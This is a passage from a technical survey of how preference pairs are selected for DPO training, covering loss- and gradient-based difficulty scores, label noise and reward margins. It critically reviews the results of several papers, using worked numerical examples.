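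Some of the difference may come from training settings, because Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for their own method but took the results for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper. They also chose to keep 50% after looking at results on the same 805 prompts. That choice alone could hardly produce gains of this size, but it probably makes them look somewhat larger than they are.

The models also lost some ability in mathematics. On GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, Mistral scored 14.5% after Selective DPO and 30.4% after ordinary DPO. The other three models lost between 0.8 and 6.1 points. Gao and colleagues point out that many hard pairs involve mathematics, and that Mistral often gave the right answer in the wrong format. When they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, Mistral's score rose to 28.6%. At least some of the added pairs were therefore useful for mathematics, even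 if they were not useful for the chat benchmark.

### Were the hardest pairs simply mislabelled?

Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs do harm mainly because they are too difficult for the model, not because their labels are wrong. To test this, they sorted Argilla-7k by held-out loss, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40%, and trained Mistral on the result. Performance still fell when training reached the hard pairs.

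This test can detect wrong labels only if they make up most of the block. Swapping every label in a block turns a share w of wrong labels into a share 1 − w. Suppose the dataset has 7,000 pairs and a quarter of the hardest 40%, or 2,800 pairs, have wrong labels. Swapping all 2,800 labels corrects 700 and spoils 2,100, so the number of errors triples. The swap reduces errors only if more than 1,400 labels in the block are wrong, which is 20% of the dataset. Few people would expect that many errors in a dataset known for its clean labels. The test also can't detect ambiguous pairs, because their labels are arbitrary both before and after the swap. The result therefore rules out a hard block that is mostly mislabelled, but it is what one would expect if a quarter or a third of the block were mislabelled.

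An earlier experiment shows that swapping labels can help on a narrower group of pairs. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on a dataset of human preferences and ranked the pairs by average external margin, which gives nearly the same order as ranking by those models' loss. Reward models trained only on the 20% of pairs with the lowest margins did worse than chance on validation pairs, and swapping the labels improved them. Reward models trained on the next 20% performed at about chance, so those labels carried almost no information.

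Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 relabel validation pairs. It agreed with only 16.4% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, and with 54.4% among pairs with margins near zero. Their dataset is noisier than Argilla-7k and they trained reward models instead of using DPO, so the percentages may not apply to DPO on Argilla-7k. Still, the results show that wrong labels can be concentrated among the pairs with the lowest margins, with ambiguous pairs just above them.

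Gao and colleagues' examples support the same conclusion. They print the three pairs with the highest held-out loss in Argilla-7k. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation to be added to a short phrase. The rejected response only adds the punctuation, while the chosen one goes on to write a travel description that the prompt didn't ask for. In another, the chosen response is a gushing, childlike answer to a multiple-choice question, and the rejected one is "Yes." In the three easiest pairs, the rejected responses are the childlike ones. A model that has learned from such pairs to avoid this style will have a high loss on any pair where the chosen response uses it. Gao and colleagues describe the hardest pairs as likely to be mislabelled, among other problems.

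By contrast, the examples from around the 60% mark, where performance starts to fall, are correctly labelled but difficult. The tasks include adding a 15-digit number to an 8-digit one and translating Japanese into Filipino. Three pairs from each part of the ranking are weak evidence, but they suggest that the hard block contains both kinds of pair, with the correctly labelled ones nearer the cut-off.

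The same paper includes a more informative test than the block swap, in which Gao and colleagues swapped labels in UltraFeedback only where ArmoRM identified an error. This raised the raw win rate by 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama, a small fraction of Selective DPO's gain. So the errors that ArmoRM can find explain little of the benefit. The test does not show how much harm comes from errors ArmoRM misses and from ambiguous pairs, which Selective DPO removes but a swap keeps.

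More recent methods make such decisions pair by pair. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the implicit margin to estimate how likely each label is to be right, reversed or a tie, and weights the loss accordingly. According to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), PerpCorrect uses the difference in perplexity between the two responses to look for wrong labels. A later section compares ways of telling hard pairs from mislabelled ones.

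### Larger models and harder pairs

Gao and colleagues' experiment with three sizes of Qwen-2.5 gives better support for the idea that some pairs are too hard. The best share of Argilla-7k rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. If wrong labels were the only problem, one might expect the best share to stay the same, because the same labels would be wrong for all three models.

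However, each model size had its own ranking, and another possible explanation is that larger models are better at ranking wrong labels last. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong. A perfect ranking puts them all in the last 15%, so a developer can keep 85% of the data. A poorer ranking scatters them over the last 35%, so the best cut-off comes earlier. The best share of data to keep would then rise with model size even if no pair were too hard for any of the models. Training all three sizes on the same ranking would help separate the two explanations. Gao and colleagues did try the 3-billion-parameter model's ranking on the 7-billion one. It helped somewhat, but less than the larger model's own ranking, which is consistent with both explanations.

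In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern without using loss. They sampled ten responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a reward model, and counted a prompt as hard if the average score was low. They then built preference pairs from the model's own best and worst responses. For an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, training on the hardest quarter of prompts gave a length-controlled win rate of 24.2%, compared with 29.5% for the same number of easier prompts (averaged over three random draws). For a Mistral model, the figures were 26.0% and 28.6%. Adding the hardest quarter to the rest of the data made both models slightly worse.

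For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a more capable model of the same size as Tülu, the gap almost disappeared, at 34.3% and 34.8%. If difficulty is the cause, it depends on what the model can already do as well as on its number of parameters. Annotator error cannot explain this result, because all the labels came from a reward model, but that reward model may be less reliable on hard prompts.

### Attempts to repeat the result

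Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used Selective DPO as a baseline for their own method in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They followed the original set-up with the difficulty scores that Gao and colleagues released, and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table gives their AlpacaEval 2 win rates in per cent.

| Model and training data | Raw: DPO | Raw: Selective DPO | Length-controlled: DPO | Length-controlled: Selective DPO |
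|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 16.8 | 30.4 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 4.7 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, Argilla-7k | 12.2 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 20.3 | 1.1 | 19.5 | 3.3 |

Only the first row reproduces a large gain, which disappears when the benchmark corrects for length. The changes for Mistral and Qwen are about the size of the sampling error with 805 prompts. The score in the last row is so low that the training run may have failed. Pang and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own method than a rival's, so these results don't refute Selective DPO, but they suggest that its gains depend heavily on the training settings and on how the judge treats long answers.

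Their own method trained on the comparison only in the easy pairs. In the hard pairs, it trained the model to imitate the chosen response, which gave better length-controlled results than dropping those pairs. They define hard pairs by the gap between two ratings, not by loss, but the result shows that a pair can be a poor comparison and still contain a response worth learning from.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite of Selective DPO. They computed implicit margins with a separate DPO-trained model and kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. Negative margins rank lowest, so these pairs have the highest loss under that model. On four datasets, training on the selected pairs gave length-controlled win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than training on a random 10%, and matched or beat training on the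 full data. Each of these leads is within the benchmark's sampling error, but all four are in the same direction.

Qi and colleagues also report beating Gao and colleagues' method. But they describe it as selecting pairs by margin and by a reward model's uncertainty, which is not how Selective DPO works, so the comparison doesn't settle which end of the ranking is better. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, as the previous section showed, the 5% of pairs that Selective DPO kept also beat a random 5% on preference accuracy. So small subsets from both ends of a loss ranking have beaten random selection, but the scoring models, data and tests differed.

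## Does a large gradient mark a useful example or a mislabelled one?

The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss changes with each of the model's parameters. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient, so the gradient's norm (its length) shows how large an update an example would cause. Choosing the examples with the largest norms is one way to look for those that would teach a model most, but in DPO the norm depends partly on the loss and, like the loss, doesn't reliably separate hard pairs from mislabelled ones.

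### The gradient of one pair

The DPO loss on a pair is L = −log σ(m), and its slope with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m). The reference policy never changes, so the gradient of m involves only the model in training. It is β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Multiplying the slope by this gradient gives the formula that Rafailov and colleagues derived, and its norm is

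‖∇L‖ = β × σ(−m) × ‖∇log π(chosen | x) − ∇log π(rejected | x)‖

Since β is the same for every pair, only the weight σ(−m) and the difference between the two response gradients affect the ranking. The weight adds nothing to the loss. Because L = −log σ(m), we have σ(m) = e^(−L), and therefore

σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m) = 1 − e^(−L)

This rises whenever the loss rises, so ranking pairs by their weight gives exactly the same order as ranking them by loss.

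The weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0. In the earlier example, where the model prefers "Paris" to "Lyon" by a margin of 4, the weight is 0.018 with the right label and 0.982 with the wrong one, about 55 times larger. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the difference between the response gradients but doesn't change its size, so the gradient norm also grows about 55 times. In general, swapping the labels at a margin of m multiplies the norm by e^m, which is about 7 at a margin of 2.

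Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight altogether can make the model degenerate. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead reshapes the weight so that it peaks near a margin of 0 and falls again when the model strongly disagrees with the label. At the paper's usual setting, the new weight is about 0.07 at a margin of 4, 1.0 at 0 and 0.31 at −4, so mislabelling a pair that would have a margin of 4 multiplies its weight by less than 5.

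They tested this loss on UltraFeedback with a Mistral model. After they swapped 40% of the labels, it gave a win rate of 86.3%, compared with 82.7% for DPO. With the original labels it gave 89.2%, slightly less than DPO's 90.6%, a figure they took from earlier work. Damping large gradients helped when many labels were wrong, but may have slightly lowered the win rate when fewer were.

It is less clear how far wrong labels collect at the top of the ranking. Liang and colleagues also swapped labels in a dataset of summaries and trained Llama-2-7B on it with DPO. Among the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, about 34% had swapped labels. They swapped either 20% or 40% of all labels, so 34% is at best modestly above the overall rate.

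Their theory suggests a reason. If 60% of annotators would prefer response A to response B, and 30% of labels are swapped, the model that fits the data best gives A a probability of only 54%. A pair labelled A then has only a slightly lower loss than a similar pair labelled B, and the losses become equal if the model underestimates A's probability by four percentage points on both pairs. Loss therefore separates wrong labels from right ones on questions with a clear answer, such as the capital of France, but not when annotators are closely divided.

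### Length, wording and direction

Any information the gradient norm provides beyond the loss comes from the difference between the response gradients, which depends heavily on the text. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient is too. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) points out that the longer response therefore contributes more to the update. If every token's gradient had the same size, a response four times as long would have a gradient twice as large if the directions were unrelated, and four times as large if they all agreed.

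Developers can correct for length by averaging over tokens instead of summing, as the technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) does. But adding this correction to a variant of DPO clearly lowered the results on two benchmarks in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026).

Shared wording, by contrast, shrinks a pair's gradient. Where both responses begin with the same words, their gradients for those words are identical and cancel. After the first difference, a word that appears in both responses follows different text, so its gradients cancel only partly. Two solutions to the shirt problem that differ only in the last line can therefore have a smaller gradient norm than two unrelated essays about photosynthesis, even though that line is what the model should learn from the pair.

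Surprising tokens also raise the norm. The gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so, as *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, updates are larger for responses that are already improbable. The gradient of the probability also shrinks as the probability approaches zero, which limits this effect. *InfoPO* (2025) therefore overstates it when it describes the norm as becoming extremely large as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. For a choice between two tokens, the gradient with respect to the scores that the model converts into probabilities has a norm of √2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the token in the text. The norm is 0.014 for a token with a probability of 99% and 1.40 for one with 1%, and it cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41. Still, an odd name or a typing error can contribute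 a hundred times as much as a predictable word.

Even after correcting for length and wording, the norm measures only the size of an update. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that a small update helps only if it points along the gradient of whatever the developer wants to improve. The correct and mislabelled versions of the "Paris" pair push the model in exactly opposite directions. At the first training step, every pair has a weight of ½, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes, so the two versions have the same norm. Later sections cover influence functions, which take direction into account, and two proposals that build on the DPO gradient: Qi and colleagues' argument for small-margin pairs, and ActiveDPO, an active learning method.

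### GraNd and EL2N

Researchers first tried selecting training examples by gradient norm on image classifiers. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) defined an example's GraNd score as its gradient norm at a given point in training, averaged over networks with different random starting weights. They proved that leaving an example out of a training step can change how fast the loss on any other example falls, but by no more than a constant times the omitted example's gradient norm. Examples with small norms are therefore safe to drop at that step, while those with large norms may matter a lot or may have gradients that cancel out.

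EL2N, their score that takes less compute, measures the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the label, which counts as a probability of 1 for the named class and 0 for the others. If a network gives a picture a 90% probability of showing a cat and 10% of showing a dog, EL2N is 0.14 when the label is "cat" and 1.27 when it is "dog". For a preference pair, which has only two possible outcomes, EL2N equals √2 × σ(−m), so it ranks pairs in the same order as the DPO loss.

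Using EL2N scores from early in training, Paul and colleagues could drop half of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, without losing accuracy. But the highest-scoring pictures were not the most useful. They ranked the pictures by score and trained on a window of 40% of them, moving the window up the ranking. Accuracy was highest when the window left out about the top 500. After they gave 10% of the pictures random labels, the best window left out more. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they kept only a small part of the set, made up of the highest-scoring pictures, probably because whole groups of ordinary pictures were missing.

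The original paper also reported that GraNd worked before any training, which would have made it possible to select examples without first training a model. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, could not replicate this. Before training, GraNd did no better than random selection, and it closely tracked the norm of the input, which depends only on the picture's pixel values. The reason is easiest to see in a simple linear classifier, whose gradient norm is the prediction error times the input's norm. An untrained classifier makes roughly the same error on every picture, so its gradient norm varies mainly with the input's norm.

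Kirsch traced the original result to a bug in a software library. The library loaded the latest checkpoint when a program requested step 0, so the supposedly untrained networks had already been trained. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper. Kirsch did replicate the results for GraNd scores from later in training.

DPO has a similar problem at the start of training. Every pair has a weight of ½, so the gradient norm ranks pairs only by how much the gradients of their two responses differ. A fine-tuned language model is far from a random network, so this difference may reflect more than length and wording, but its size is the same whichever response the annotator chose.

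### Preference perplexity

Computing a gradient for every pair takes about as much computation as training on it. Chi Zhang, Jiacheng Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, propose a cheaper substitute for online DPO, in which the model writes responses to each question during training and a reward model picks the chosen and rejected ones. Their score, preference perplexity, is

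log π(rejected | x) − log π(chosen | x)

The score is high when the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. It needs no reference policy, and the model has already computed both log-probabilities while generating the responses.

Chi Zhang and colleagues derive the score from the gradient norm. Their method, DOTA, resets the reference policy to the current model whenever the two drift too far apart. With β = 0.1 and their preferred threshold, this keeps m between about −0.32 and 0.32, and the weight σ(−m) between 0.42 and 0.58. The norm then depends mainly on the gradient of the difference log π(rejected | x) − log π(chosen | x). The argument is sound up to this point, but they then replace the gradient of this difference with the difference itself, without proving that the two rank pairs alike. In general they do not, since swapping the labels of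 a pair turns a preference perplexity of 50 into −50 but leaves the gradient norm unchanged when m = 0.

The score also depends on length. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, lengthening the chosen response by 100 tokens adds 50 to the score. Preference perplexity is therefore best treated as a separate heuristic that only experiments can justify.

DOTA uses it to decide which questions deserve responses at all:

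1. Generate pairs for a random 3% of the questions, and use them to adjust an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, so that questions leading to similar pairs get similar numbers.
2. Sort all the questions into clusters.
3. Pick the cluster with the highest average preference perplexity plus a bonus for clusters that DOTA has rarely sampled, and generate pairs for some of its questions. Repeat until the pairs cover 30% of the questions.
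4. Train on these pairs, reset the reference policy and begin the next of three rounds.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Compute is in units of 10¹⁸ operations, and scores are averages in per cent. The benchmarks with fixed answers cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Language models score the open-ended tasks.

| Pairs used for training | Compute | Fixed answers | Open-ended tasks |
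|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% of questions | 5.8 | 39.3 | 57.2 |
| All questions | 19.8 | 42.4 | 62.0 |
| Top 30% by preference perplexity, after generating all pairs | 10.8 | 42.7 | 61.8 |
| DOTA, 30% of questions | 6.0 | 42.8 | 61.9 |

DOTA matched training on everything with less than a third of the compute. Random selection used just as little compute, so the saving comes from using fewer questions, while preference perplexity improves accuracy. The third row tests the score most directly because it involves no clustering. It beats random selection by about 3.5 points on questions with fixed answers, where longer responses should bring little advantage. Two smaller Qwen models showed the same pattern.

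The paper's accuracy figures for a version of DOTA that skips step 1 are doubtful. They match the figures for random selection to two decimals on all three models, but a different table shows this version beating random selection by 3.2 points on open-ended tasks for Llama. The matching figures probably repeat the random baseline by mistake.

### The same score as a sign of a wrong label

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, interpret nearly the same score in the opposite way. Their method, PerpCorrect, computes the log-perplexity of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, which is roughly preference perplexity per token. They treat a high value as a sign that the label is wrong, and flip the label.

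One test used a preference dataset in which 20% of the labels had been deliberately flipped. Under a model that had not yet learned the preferences, flipped and correct pairs had indistinguishable scores. Training the scoring model on a small set of clean pairs (about 50 are enough) began to separate the two groups, and further rounds of training on the most reliable pairs separated them much more clearly.

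A large gradient can mark either kind of example, depending on how good the model is. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and the model's mistakes are independent of the labelling errors. A model that orders 80% of pairs correctly disagrees with the label on 26% of pairs. That 26% consists of 18% where the model is wrong and 8% where the label is wrong, so about 31% of the disagreements are labelling errors. Once the model orders 95% of pairs correctly, it disagrees with only 14% of labels, and 68% of those labels are wrong. A rule that selects pairs where the model disagrees with the label would therefore find mostly useful examples at first and mostly labelling errors later.

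DOTA also gets its labels from a reward model, whose mistakes may be less frequent or less harmful than random flips. When Chi Zhang and colleagues switched to a weaker reward model, DOTA's average lead over random selection across three models stayed at about four points on open-ended tasks. This suggests that DOTA can tolerate ordinary reward-model errors, but does not show what would happen if many labels were reversed.

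### Rank-variance scores

Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, looked for a score that is low for both very easy and mislabelled examples. They tested it only on image classifiers. They briefly train three small networks on the noisy data and rank the pictures by loss under each one, from nearly 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. From these ranks they compute two scores:

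- total rank variance, which is r(1 − r), where r is the picture's average rank
- DR-IS, which is the variance of the picture's rank across the networks

A mislabelled picture tends to be among the hardest for every network, while a hard but correctly labelled picture may rank high in difficulty under one network and low under another. If a picture's ranks under three networks are 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, its total rank variance is 0.02 and its DR-IS score is below 0.0001. If the ranks are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the total rank variance is 0.24 and the DR-IS score is 0.06.

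Horváth and colleagues also prove when selecting by loss must fail. If a score ranks a random mislabelled example above a random correct one more than about 81% of the time, the highest-scoring quarter of the data contains at least as large a share of wrong labels as the full dataset. In a CIFAR-10 test with 25% wrong labels, the loss under one small network ranked the mislabelled example higher 93% of the time, and 77% of the pictures in the highest-loss quarter had wrong labels.

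The next table shows test accuracy (%) after training on a quarter of CIFAR-10. In the last column, the wrong labels are on the pictures with the largest gradient norms. AUM, an older method, is used here to keep the pictures that the networks classify most confidently during training.

| Selection rule | Original labels | 10% wrong, at random | 25% wrong, on large-gradient pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
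| Random | 87.8 | 81.8 | 74.7 |
| Highest EL2N | 83.6 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
| Highest AUM | 80.6 | 82.9 | 79.7 |
| Highest DR-IS | 87.3 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Highest total rank variance | 86.4 | 87.1 | 85.9 |

EL2N did worse than random selection even with the original labels, and when 25% of the labels were wrong, it did no better than guessing among ten classes. In the last column, AUM kept almost no wrong labels, but most of the pictures it kept were easy, so it did much worse than total rank variance.

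Wrong labels did less damage when Horváth and colleagues kept all the pictures but drew those with large gradients more often. Their method scales down the updates from pictures it draws more often. When a random 25% of labels were wrong, it reached 86.0% accuracy, compared with 77.7% for uniform drawing, even though it drew mislabelled pictures 2.5 times as often. But when the wrong labels were on the large-gradient pictures, 83% of its draws were mislabelled and accuracy fell to 10%.

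Rank variance may help less with preference pairs, because many are ambiguous. On Food-101, a set of food pictures with ambiguous labels, DR-IS only matched random selection and total rank variance was 1.3 points worse. The scores also rely on wrong labels having high losses, but this tendency was weak at best in Liang and colleagues' summary data. Developers could try DR-IS on preference pairs with little extra work, because Gao and colleagues' procedure for Selective DPO already produces three held-out losses per pair, though it uses only their average.

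## Are preference pairs with large or small reward margins better?

A preference pair has two kinds of reward margin. The implicit margin, m, is the one the DPO loss uses. The external margin is the gap between the scores that a separate reward model gives the two responses. Some researchers recommend keeping pairs with large margins, and others recommend small ones. For external margins, most of the evidence favours large ones, though not always the very largest. For implicit margins, two groups got conflicting results on the same dataset, and their set-ups differ in too many ways to say why.

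### Keeping the smallest implicit margins

Qi and colleagues selected the 10% of pairs with the lowest m, mainly using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had tuned with DPO. They then trained two different models on the selected pairs, a small Gemma reward model and an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. They did this on four datasets of 61,000 to 385,000 pairs.

They report that the selected 10% beat the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases. Their tables show 64%, from 11 of 20 comparisons for the reward models and 7 of 8 for DPO. The 20 comparisons overlap, because for each dataset they count both the overall score on a benchmark called RewardBench and its four category scores. The selected pairs beat the full data on the overall score for only one of the four datasets.

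The selected pairs beat a random 10% sample on all four datasets, by 1.3 to 4.0 points overall. These gains came mostly from chat and safety. On reasoning, the selected pairs did worse than the full data on all four datasets and worse than the random sample on three. The biggest drop was on the Skywork dataset, where the reward model scored 61.4% on reasoning with the selected pairs and 83.5% with the full data.

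Qi and colleagues use the gradient factor σ(−m) to justify choosing small margins. They assume that m is never negative in well-labelled data, in which case the factor is largest, at ½, when m = 0. The model is also most uncertain about a pair with m = 0, because it gives the label a probability of 50%.

However, they rank pairs by the signed value of m, which puts negative margins first. The two justifications no longer agree when m is negative. At m = −2 the gradient factor has risen to 0.88, but the model is no more uncertain than at m = 2, since it gives the label a probability of 12% instead of 88%. The ranking therefore favours pairs in which the scoring model gives the rejected response the higher reward. If that model agrees with 75% of the labels, a quarter of all pairs have a negative m, including all of the lowest 10%.

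The gradient argument also concerns the wrong model. The factor used to rank the pairs comes from the model that scores them, while the model being trained starts with the same factor on every pair.

One of their experiments suggests that pairs with the very lowest margins are harmful. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences, the reward model scored 62.8% when trained on the 5% of pairs with the lowest margins, 70.6% with the lowest 10% and 71.1% with the lowest 15%. A shortage of data is unlikely to be the cause, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and 6,100 pairs from UltraFeedback were enough to reach 73.3%. Wrong labels are a more plausible cause, because reward models trained on the pairs with the lowest external margins in another human dataset did worse than chance, as described in an earlier section.

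### Keeping the largest margins

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, recommend the opposite. Their method, BeeS, combines both kinds of margin:

1. Train a small model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from the dataset, and use it to compute the implicit margin of every pair. (They leave out β, so their margins are m/β.)
2. Compute the external margin of every pair with a reward model.
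3. Turn each margin into a rough probability that the label is right, p = (margin − L)/(U − L), after cutting off margins below L or above U.
4. Combine the two probabilities into p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)], and keep the pairs with the highest result.

Two probabilities of 0.9 combine to 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.69, so a pair needs two large margins to rank near the top. The conversion in step 3 is crude. Deng and colleagues set L to −2, so if U is 8, a margin of 0 becomes a probability of 0.2, although a tie should give 0.5. BeeS therefore scores small margins lower than it would with true probabilities.

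Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback or similar datasets that BeeS selects reportedly improves AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 3 to 8 points over training on the full dataset. That range holds only if one takes whichever win rate improved more for each model, raw or length-controlled. The length-controlled gains alone run from 0.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to 8.0 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

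In another experiment, they tested the margins separately. After removing outliers, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs with the highest margins, 2,000 with margins near zero and 2,000 with the lowest. The table gives win rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4.

| Pairs used for training | Summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
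| Highest external margin | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margin near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Lowest external margin | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Highest implicit margin | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Lowest implicit margin | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

The pairs with the lowest margins did far worse than random ones in all six comparisons. This conflicts with Qi and colleagues' results on UltraFeedback, where the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins were slightly better than a random 10%.

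Pairs with margins near zero also did worse than randomly chosen pairs in every comparison, though some of these differences are only three or four points, which is within the noise of a test with 400 prompts. But choosing pairs with a large margin of one kind didn't always help. Training on the pairs with the highest implicit margins produced poor summaries, and training on those with the highest external margins gave no benefit on dialogue. Only BeeS did well on all three datasets.

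Deng and colleagues also found that the training loss fell as fast on the lowest-margin pairs as on the highest-margin ones, but stayed high on pairs with margins near zero. A model therefore learns reversed preferences quickly if they are consistently reversed, and the damage appears only when the model is tested.

### The argument that noise shrinks the reward

Deng and colleagues argue that large margins help because noisy labels make a model learn rewards that are too small, and selecting pairs with large margins makes up for this. The numbers below are an illustration.

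1. Suppose that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The true margin M of a pair is then a weighted sum of the differences between its two responses.
2. The annotator makes an error ζ, which is zero on average, and so prefers the better response with probability σ(M + ζ) instead of σ(M).
3. The curve σ flattens out above zero, so an error that lowers the margin reduces this probability by more than an equal error in the other direction raises it. If M is 2 and ζ is equally likely to be 2 or −2, the probability is either 0.98 or 0.50. The average is 0.74, compared with 0.88 for an annotator who makes no errors.
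4. A model that learns from many such labels can only match the average. A probability of 0.74 corresponds to a margin of 1.05, so the model learns weights about half their true size. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage.
5. Now keep only the pairs with a large measured margin, M + ζ. Errors rarely reverse the labels of these pairs. The errors among them are also positive more often than negative, because a positive error helps a pair pass the cut-off. The labels therefore look more clear-cut than they should, and the model learns weights that are too large.
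6. Since noise makes the weights too small and selection makes them too large, the two effects can offset each other.

Steps 3 and 4 are sound when the errors are small compared with the margin, but this shrinkage need not be harmful. Halving every weight doesn't change the ranking of responses. In DPO, it makes the model move half as far from the reference policy, which a developer could correct by halving β. Noise does more harm when it distorts some features more than others, for example when annotators overrate long answers. Selecting pairs with large margins would not fix that distortion, and would make it worse if the reward model also overrates long answers.

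Step 5 assumes that the measured margin contains the same errors as the label, which is true if one reward model both labels the pairs and measures the margins. In BeeS, other models measure the margins. If their errors are unrelated to the annotator's, a large measured margin gives no information about whether ζ was positive, and the inflation in step 5 largely disappears. The remaining reason to prefer large margins is that fewer of the labels are wrong.

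Nothing in the argument ensures that the two effects cancel, either. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that if a model can fit all the selected labels perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the developer has to stop training early or limit the weights in some other way. They had a similar problem when they lowered β to 0.01 and trained two models on 6,000 large-margin pairs. The models sometimes produced repetitive or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. A lower learning rate or a single pass through the data prevented this.

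The same simple model of rewards also suggests that margins can be too large. With a single feature and no extra errors, the information one label gives about the feature's weight is proportional to M²σ(M)σ(−M). This is 0 at M = 0, peaks at 0.44 when M = 2.4, and falls to 0.09 at M = 6. A label teaches little about the weight if the pair is tied, because the label is random, or if the margin is very large, because the label is nearly certain in advance.

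### Alignment potential

A large external margin and a small implicit margin can both be signs of a useful preference pair if the two measure different things. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* that the ideal solution of the DPO problem has implicit margins equal to the true reward margins. They therefore treat the external margin as the target and the implicit margin as the model's current position, so the difference between them shows how much the model still has to learn from the pair.

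In one example, the external margin is 6.9 and the implicit margin is 6.3. A developer would keep this pair when selecting for large external margins but drop it when selecting for small implicit margins. The two margins differ by only 0.6, so the model has little left to learn from the pair.

The plain difference has a weakness, which Huang and colleagues illustrate with a question about a film plot. The prompt asks what Zulu soldiers are called and tells the model to reply "No answer" if the text doesn't say. It doesn't, but the reward model prefers the response "Impis" by 6.2. The language model correctly prefers the other response, with an implicit margin of −5.5. The difference is 11.7, about seven times the dataset's average, so this mislabelled pair would rank near the top. To avoid this, they subtract absolute values:

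alignment potential = |external margin| − |implicit margin|

The film pair now scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4 to check pairs from the top 10% of each ranking, its judgments matched the labels more often in the ranking that uses absolute values.

This protection has a drawback when the model itself is wrong. If the model strongly prefers the wrong solution to the shirt problem, its implicit margin is large and negative, but alignment potential treats the pair as if the model had already learned it. The formula therefore works well only if the reward model is usually wrong when it strongly disagrees with the language model.

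Every pair has m = 0 before training, so Huang and colleagues replace m with the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, multiplied by a constant. This likelihood gap shows which response is more probable per token under the model, which is not the same as what a DPO-trained model has learned about preferences. They also have to choose how heavily to weight the gap against the external margin, and their choice varied across datasets and experiments.

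They tested the score on pairs of responses that Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B had written to UltraFeedback prompts. Training on the 40% of pairs with the highest alignment potential beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points of length-controlled win rate. Selecting only by large external margins or only by small likelihood gaps gave smaller improvements. The methods ranked in the same order with a different reward model, and with DPO instead of SimPO, the variant they used for most runs.

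Huang and colleagues also prove that always training on the pair with the largest difference takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. The proof assumes that the true rewards are known and that learning about one response reveals nothing about any other. It also uses a score that ranks pairs highly when the model orders them badly wrong, and alignment potential leaves those pairs out. The proof is therefore weak support for alignment potential, the score they use in practice.

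### Large external margins

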